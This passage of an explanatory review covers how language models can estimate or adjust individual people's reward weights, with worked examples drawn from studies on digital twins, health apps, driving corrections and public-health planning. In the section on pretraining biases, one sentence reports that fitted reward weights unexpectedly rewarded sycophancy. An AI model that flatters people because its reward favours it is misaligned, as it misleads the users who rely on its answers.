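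| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.75 means the twin was off by a quarter of the scale on average. The hundreds of extra answers didn't significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation, which means the twins became somewhat better at telling people apart.

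By the formula above, a correlation of 0.197 means the error can be at most 2% lower than if the true group average were used as the prediction for everyone. The twins probably did worse than this baseline, because their mean answer was typically a third of a standard deviation away from the human mean. The prompt with no personal information gives the model's idea of an average person, not the average of real people's answers, so it can't replace the baseline.

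The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues got these results with GPT-4.1. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero.

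None of the 19 studies estimated reward weights, and their results varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. The correlation was 0.555 for one outcome, how strongly people felt a lack of control. How someone trades time against care might be similarly predictable, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Predicting how people respond to a health app

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, come closer to reward functions. They work on apps that help people to stop smoking or to look after their mental health, and that learn by reinforcement learning which kind of support to offer. A new app has no data to learn from. Albers and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model's guesses about users could fill the gap, and they had real data from four earlier studies to check against:

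| Study | What the app chooses | What the reward measures | Real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion to quit smoking | One of four persuasive strategies, or none | Effort on a preparatory activity, rated 0 to 10 | 2,366 |
| Activities to quit smoking | One of 53 activities | Progress in building six competencies | 1,710 |
| Human feedback for quitting smoking | Whether to add feedback from a person | Effort on a preparatory activity, rated 0 to 10 | 2,326 |
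| Coping challenges for mental well-being | One of four kinds of challenge | Whether the user completes it, with a cost that encourages variety | 5,199 |

The reward in these studies is an outcome that the app's designers chose to measure. It doesn't show how much a user minds the effort or what they would rather do with the evening.

Albers and colleagues described a user's current state and the support the app offered to a model, then asked it to predict the reward and the user's next state. In the human-feedback study, the user might think preparing to quit is unimportant, feel confident about doing it and have little interest in feedback. The researchers tried five open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, with ten rewordings of each prompt. They also asked people, mostly students and others who were easy to recruit, to make the same predictions. Each person judged 32 situations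 from one of the studies.

They first used the predictions to train policies and tested them in simulations built from the real data. Policies based on any of the models beat both random choices and the worst possible policy. The best models did about as well as the human raters. But only Llama 3.3 70B in the human-feedback study roughly matched a policy trained on real data. In the coping study, Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose policy beat one that ignored how users respond and relied on the simulation's fixed rules.

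The researchers also measured how far the predicted rewards were from the real ones, and compared the models with a simple baseline that predicted the mean reward in every situation. Nearly all the models beat this baseline in the human-feedback study, but only one did in the persuasion study. People's predictions in the persuasion study were less accurate than the baseline.

Estimates from 40 to 200 real samples per action, depending on the study, were better than those of any model or of the human raters. For the feedback app, which has two actions, that is at most 400 samples. The error in the model's estimates stopped falling after about 200 guesses per action.

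Changing the prompt did not consistently help either. Step-by-step reasoning helped in some studies and hurt in others. Adding a few real examples generally improved the predictions of users' next states, but in the human-feedback study it made the reward predictions worse. Rewording a prompt sometimes changed the results considerably, so Albers and colleagues recommend using more than one version.

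They argue that newer models are unlikely to do much better because the best ones already match human raters, but that doesn't follow. The raters were predicting strangers' behaviour from two or more facts about their state, and some said afterwards that they needed to know more about the people. Real data gave better estimates than the raters did, so there is room to improve on the raters, though perhaps not from such short descriptions.

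The human-feedback study tests groups rather than individuals. It sorts users into 12 states, using three levels of importance, two of confidence and two of interest in feedback. With two actions, the reward function is a table of 24 averages. Two smokers in the same state get the same prediction, even if one always tries hard and the other never does. The results support using a model's guesses to start an app before any data exist, but they don't show that a model can estimate how users in the same state differ.

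### The missing test for individuals

A limited search of preprints on driving, travel and human movement found no study that had a language model estimate a real person's reward weights from general knowledge and then checked those weights against that person's choices. The search did not cover the medical literature, where such a test may exist.

Several projects come close to estimating a person's reward weights from a model's knowledge of people. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (2025) gives a language model a traveller group's demographics and a formula for the group's preferences, and asks it to pick a label such as "time efficiency", "cost saving" or "comfort seeking". A later prompt compares the predicted means of transport with the one the individual chose. This checks the predictions against real choices, but a label is much coarser than a weight. The method also uses the traveller's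 choices to correct its predictions, so the results don't show what the model could have known before seeing them.

In *Drive My Way* (2026), each combination of a style command and a traffic scene gets its own weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, which experts then revise. Two drivers who give the same command in the same scene would start with the same weights. *MAPLE* (2024) asks a language model for the weights in a person's reward, but the prompt includes that person's instruction, so the weights don't come from general knowledge alone. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much a model itself would pay for features, which is different from what any customer would pay.

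A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask 100 managers for a short description of themselves and their work, then have each choose between 40 pairs of robot runs. A language model would estimate each manager's weights from the description alone. The researchers would then compare how well four sets of weights predict the manager's last 20 choices: the model's estimate, the group's average, the model's estimate from another manager's description, and weights fitted to the manager's own first 20 choices. If the model's estimate did no better than the average, it would be no use for personal trade-offs. If it did better, comparing it with the fitted weights would show how many questions it could replace. That number might be small, because in Shi and Knox's scheme six well-chosen questions were enough to locate the knock penalty to within 0.1.

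### Biases from pretraining

A language model's estimates can also be wrong in the same direction for everyone. The relevant experiments are on reward models, which are language models retrained on preference labels to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of them, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored words as answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama tended to rank words about freedom and achievement higher, while those built on Gemma tended to rank words about love and friendship higher.

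The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference before any preference training. To rule out later training as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical labels and settings. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but didn't close with 77,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to make it small. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000.

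A written reward function is different, because the language model stops influencing the scores once it has written the code. Most of the answers that Christian and colleagues studied were also single words, which are very different from the penalty for a knock. Their results therefore don't show that written weights carry the same biases. But those weights do come from a pretrained model, and a preference for freedom over friendship could plausibly affect how it balances a driver's speed against the passengers' comfort. Gaebler and colleagues' fitted weights, which unexpectedly rewarded sycophancy, are an example of a model's leanings ending up in a readable reward.

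This kind of bias can do more damage than compression. Suppose the model in the warehouse example overvalues time and adds 0.2 to every estimate, giving 0.65, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75. The estimates are still in the right order, but the mean error rises to 0.225, which is worse than giving everyone the true average. A test that measures only order or correlation would not detect the added error.

The bias may also be larger for some people than for others. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's value of time was more realistic for high earners. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The same prompt could therefore produce a reasonable estimate for a manager who resembles the people a model represents well and a poor one for a colleague who doesn't.

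One check that requires no data on human choices is to ask models from different families to estimate the same people's weights. If one family consistently puts more weight on time than another, at least one of them is biased. Agreement is less informative, because the models may share a bias. A bias is much easier to fix in a written reward than in a reward model. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to shrink the gap between Gemma and Llama, whereas the manager with the glassware may only have to change one number.

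## Correcting the weights with a person's own words and choices

The manager with the glassware probably won't edit a reward weight. She is more likely to tell the robot to be careful, push it away from a shelf, or pick one of two routes. All of these are evidence about her trade-offs, and a program can use them to adjust a general guess at the weights to fit her.

### From an instruction to a set of weights

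In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT turn a user's instruction into reward weights for a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. The five reward terms were saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. Someone with a sleeping child would want a high weight on safety so that the robot doesn't bump into things, while someone in a hurry would want a high weight on time. During training, the program drew new random weights for each run and gave them to the policy as an input, so a user can later change the robot's behaviour by changing the weights, without training a new policy.

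ChatGPT's prompt explained the task and the five terms. Some versions added six example instructions with answers from human experts, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or did both. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with weights fitted to one demonstration and weights fitted to preference labels. They also tried labels for which the user compares two groups of runs, each group made with its own set of weights, because differences are easier to see between groups than between single runs.

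| What the user provides | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 0.53 | |
| An instruction, with the six examples in the prompt | 0.53 | |
| An instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 60% |
| An instruction, with both | 0.48 | |
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55% |
| 500 comparisons of single runs | 0.90 | |
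| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five runs | 0.86 | 59% |

Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions. For the win rate, people read one of five scenarios and saw two runs, one made with the weights for that scenario and one with the weights for another. The win rate is how often they preferred the run that matched the scenario, and guessing would give 50%.

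The similarity scores overstate how well ChatGPT did. Equal weights on all five terms would score at least 0.45 against any set of non-negative weights, and 0.63 if the experts had split the weight evenly between two terms. Each scenario prioritised one or two terms, so ChatGPT's weights may have been no closer to the experts' than equal weights.

The win rate is better evidence, because equal weights would produce the same behaviour in every scenario and win only about half the time. ChatGPT's 60% was the second-best result, so a single instruction gives some information about the weights, though 25 group comparisons give more. The six expert examples did not help. The experts set the reference weights for written scenarios, so these tests don't show whether any of the methods can recover an individual user's trade-offs.

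### Updating a guess with three choices

An instruction produces one set of weights, but a program can also keep several sets and update their probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a language model uses a short description of the new manager to assign a 0.70 probability that she "values speed", with weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on quiet. It assigns the remaining 0.30 to "values quiet", with weights of 0.3 on time and 0.7 on quiet. The robot then offers her two routes, one better by one unit of time and the other by one unit of quiet.

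The chance that she picks the quiet route follows the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number, the rationality β:

$$P(\text{quiet}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_{\text{quiet}} - G_{\text{fast}})}}$$

At β = 0, a manager chooses a route at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the one with the higher return. At β = 2, a manager who values speed picks the quiet route 23% of the time, and one who values quiet picks it 69% of the time.

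Suppose she picks the quiet route. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each probability by the chance of that choice, which gives 0.70 × 0.231 = 0.162 for speed and 0.30 × 0.690 = 0.207 for quiet. It then rescales the two numbers so that they add up to 1, and the probability that she values speed falls to 0.44. The table shows what happens if she keeps picking the quiet route, and what would have happened if the language model had started at 0.99:

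| Quiet choices in a row | "Values speed", starting at 0.70 | "Values speed", starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the robot uses the average of the two sets of weights, it starts to favour the quiet route after two choices in the first case and after five in the second. An overconfident model therefore makes the person correct the robot more often. A model that started at exactly 1 would never change its estimate, because the probability of "values quiet" would be 0 and would stay at 0 whatever it was multiplied by.

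A few demographic facts rarely justify a starting probability of 0.99, given how poorly Peng and colleagues' digital twins distinguished between individuals. A designer can cap that probability at, say, 0.9, or check the model's probabilities against people's known choices.

The size of the update also depends on the rationality parameter β. With β = 5 instead of 2, a single quiet choice would cut the probability from 0.70 to 0.11, which is too large a change if the manager pressed the wrong button.

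The list of possible weights can also leave out the person's true ones. A manager with equal weights on time and quiet would pick each route half the time. With these numbers, a quiet choice moves the estimate slightly more than a fast one, so after many choices the program would assign nearly all the probability to weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Allowing more combinations of weights, as EARS does, avoids this.

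### What a choice of words reveals

A manager who tells a robot to "take the quiet route" reveals both her choice and her reason for it. If she had said "take the one on the left", the robot would take the same route but learn less about her preferences.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that infers what a person wants from both their choice and their wording. In their example, a customer looks at several flights and asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. Based on the choice alone, the customer might like JetBlue or might like expensive flights. But the customer could have asked for "the expensive flight" and didn't, so they more likely care about the airline.

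The model estimates how likely a person with weights *w* would be to say *u*:

$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{choice}}(u \mid w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{description}}(u \mid w)$$

The first part is the chance that the person would use these words to point out the best flight on offer. The second is the chance that they would use them to describe their preferences in general, whatever flights are available. α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the weights that would have made those words likely.

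They tested this with text from a two-player game. One player received secret weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other player tried to book it, and over several rounds could learn to book flights without asking. The models read the same messages and then picked the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

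| Evidence used | Best flight picked |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| Only the description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

For comparison, a program that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved the score significantly over using descriptions alone, but only by 1.3 percentage points.

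Descriptions were most useful early on, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences. Later messages often repeated the same preferences, while each new choice of flight still gave information about all eight features. Using the better of the two single-evidence models in each round would have raised the score to 62.9%. It is hard to tell whether someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" likes JetBlue in general or is only saying which cheap flight they mean.

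The task was easier than it would be in real life for two reasons. The players knew their weights because the researchers had assigned them, and the test used the 91 highest-scoring of the 813 games, in which the pairs had communicated best.

### Combining remarks with physical corrections

People can also correct a robot by moving it. Suppose a driver in a partly self-driving car steers away from a traffic cone. This also moves the car off the centre of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle. A program that learns only from the steering changes the weights on all three factors, although the driver may have been thinking only about the cone.

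Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a remark such as "Stay away from the cones" to resolve this. GPT-4o reads the remark together with a list of how much the correction changed each reward term. For each term it returns three things:

- a 1 if the remark is about that term and a 0 if it isn't
- a suggested change μ to the term's weight
- a confidence *m* between 0 and 1

The program then updates each weight θ:

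$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\,\sigma^2 + 1} \qquad\qquad \sigma \approx \frac{1-m}{m}$$

Here ΔΦ is the change the steering made to the term. σ gets smaller as confidence rises, so the suggested change dominates when confidence is high and the steering dominates when it is low. The number Λ is about 1 for terms the remark refers to and about a million for the others, which keeps the other weights almost fixed.

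For example, suppose the driver's correction raises the cone term by 0.5 and lowers the lane term by 0.4. Learning from the steering alone would add 0.5 to the cone weight and subtract 0.4 from the lane weight, as if the driver disliked being in the middle of the lane. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", and GPT-4o suggests a change of 2 with a confidence of 0.8, the cone weight rises by 1.91 and the lane weight stays the same. If the driver says "Be careful" instead, GPT-4o might suggest the same change with a confidence of only 0.2, and the cone weight would rise by 0.59, not much more than from the steering alone.

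A separate rule limits the suggested change to five times the size of ΔΦ. This prevents large jumps, but if a driver steers around a cone and adds "and slow down," the weight on speed won't change unless the correction also changed the speed.

The method depends on GPT-4o's suggestions being right on average and its confidence being realistic. Abi Nader and colleagues state both assumptions and leave a formal test to future work. Too much confidence in a misread remark would cause the same problem as starting at 0.99 in the two-route example.

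### How well QuickLAP recovers the weights

In the simulated tests, the driver had known reference weights. In the busiest scene, they were 50 for keeping away from other cars, 40 for keeping away from cones, 20 for staying on the road, 5 for speed, 3 for avoiding puddles and 2.5 for staying centred in the lane. The simulated driver intervened up to four times when the car got too close to a cone, with remarks that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the error in the relative sizes of the learned weights after four corrections:

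| Scene | Steering only | Steering, limited to the terms mentioned | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

According to the paper's abstract, QuickLAP reduces the error by over 70%. Compared with steering alone, the reduction was 70% and 87% in the two simpler scenes, but only 23% and 35% in the two harder ones. This may be because every remark was about cones, while the largest weight in the harder scenes was on keeping away from other cars. Four corrections about cones provide little information about that weight. If the error compares weights scaled to length 1, as it appears to from the formula, an error of 0.21 in the busiest scene means a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

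In simulation, leaving the steering out of the update made almost no difference, because the remarks were clear and GPT-4o was still told how the steering had changed each term. Without that information, it could no longer interpret vague remarks reliably.

The steering mattered more with real people. Fifteen non-expert drivers gave corrections by steering wheel and by voice. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any reward term. One driver said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake. QuickLAP learned weights with significantly lower error than methods that used only the steering or only the remarks, and the drivers ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and more collaborative than learning from steering alone, but not clearly easier to use or more predictable.

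The delay in updating the weights could be a problem on a real road. Recording a remark, transcribing it and querying GPT-4o twice took roughly three to six seconds, so the car would often pass the cone before the new weights were ready, though they would still help with the next cone.

Before each part of the study, the drivers watched the behaviour they had to teach. As in the flight game, the experiment therefore measured how well people can teach a preference that someone gave them. Drivers could not express their own preferences, such as passing close to cones to save time.

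### Learning the reward terms from many people

QuickLAP can only adjust terms that somebody has already defined. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the terms from many people's choices instead. The reward for person *h* is

$$r_h(x, y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

where *x* is a question, *y* is a language model's answer, φ is a list of learned terms that everyone shares, and *w_h* is that person's weights. Training uses preference labels from many raters and keeps track of who gave each one. For a new person, the program freezes the shared terms and fits only the weights, which is a simple statistical problem that needs few labels.

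To test this, Barreto and colleagues created artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The system wasn't given these properties and learned 32 terms of its own. After ten comparisons from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance.

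That is a poor result for language models, but the artificial users' tastes were arbitrary, so the models' main advantage, general knowledge about people, was no help in predicting them. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at spotting such patterns.

The method needed to track which rater gave each label. When the researchers fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary reward model, trained on the same labels without rater identities, the weights did not improve predictions. Their mathematical analysis also suggests spreading a fixed number of labels over as many raters as possible, because more answers from the same few raters can't show how other people differ from them.

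In a second test, which used existing reward models in place of people, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test involved individual human users, and the method needs a large set of labels before it can serve its first user. A language model's guess needs no labels, which is why Albers and colleagues considered using one to start up health apps. The method's learned terms also have no names, so they are hard to check.

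### What people say they value and what they reward

A person's description of their own priorities is the easiest evidence to collect, but it may not match their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether the two match, using a public dataset of real people's preferences. In that dataset, 1,396 people first rated how important it was to them that an AI system's answers had qualities such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held conversations with AI models and rated the answers from 1 to 100.

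If stated priorities match what people reward, people who say they care more about a quality should give higher ratings to answers with more of it. Chen and colleagues first measured seven qualities with simple text features, and found an average effect of 0.09 rating points, which could easily be zero. However, some of these features are crude. The one for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalised words.

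When they instead used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, the effect was about ten times larger, at 0.93 points, and clearly above zero. People who said they cared about creativity favoured models that others found creative. Their stated priorities therefore reflected their preferences, but were only weakly related to the measurable features that a reward function would contain.

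Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. The importance people gave to the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded longer answers, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The program that searched for such requests missed about four out of five, so these results mostly cover the explicit ones.

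For the warehouse robot, this suggests asking the manager about particular reward terms. An answer like "I'd wait another minute to avoid a knock" is much more informative about the weights than "I value care". But the participants were rating chatbots, and nobody has run the same comparison for robots.

Personal information also barely improved predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. The most useful personal information, which included people's written feedback from other conversations, raised that share by 0.13 percentage points. A better model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

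Chen and colleagues found stable differences in what people want, especially in the weight they put on length. But most people had only about six conversations, which was too few to estimate their individual weights. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. Shi and Knox's scheme chooses each question to narrow down the weights, whereas ordinary ratings are noisy and depend on many features at once.

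### When one reward has to serve several people

Knowing each person's weights isn't enough when one decision affects several people. A health programme that can support only some of its members at a time has this problem, because giving one group more help leaves less for the others.

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), a language model writes the reward function for such a programme. It receives a planner's command and a list of demographic features, proposes reward functions, and revises them using simulated results. A "restless bandit" is a standard model for problems in which a planner repeatedly decides whom to help, and each person's situation can change whether or not they get help.

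*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same approach to data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that gives mothers preventive health advice through phone calls. The reward function calculates a number from a woman's demographic details and whether she is engaging with the programme. A planner can raise that number for the groups that should have priority.

The planner's command may not specify the trade-off. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gives "prioritize older individuals" as an example of an ambiguous aim. It could mean that age only breaks ties, or that an older woman who is engaging counts for as much as three younger ones. The number of younger women with access to help would differ greatly between these two readings.

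In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) point out that changing the reward for one group can affect other groups very differently. So they have the language model write candidate rewards, and a separate program, which they call an adjudicator, selects one. The adjudicator uses a *social welfare function*, which is a rule the user chooses for combining the results for different people or groups into one score.

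The choice of rule can change which reward ranks highest. Suppose 70% of older women and 20% of younger women stay engaged under one reward, and 45% of older women and 40% of younger women do under another. If the two groups are the same size, the first reward has the higher average, at 45% compared with 42.5%. The second ranks higher under a rule that counts only the worse-off group, because 40% of younger women stay engaged instead of 20%.

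Verma and colleagues report that their method selects more effective and balanced rewards than a language model does on its own. The method also makes the compromise visible, since anyone can read the rule and try another. But a health worker or planner picks the rule, and the women who depend on the calls may prefer a different one.
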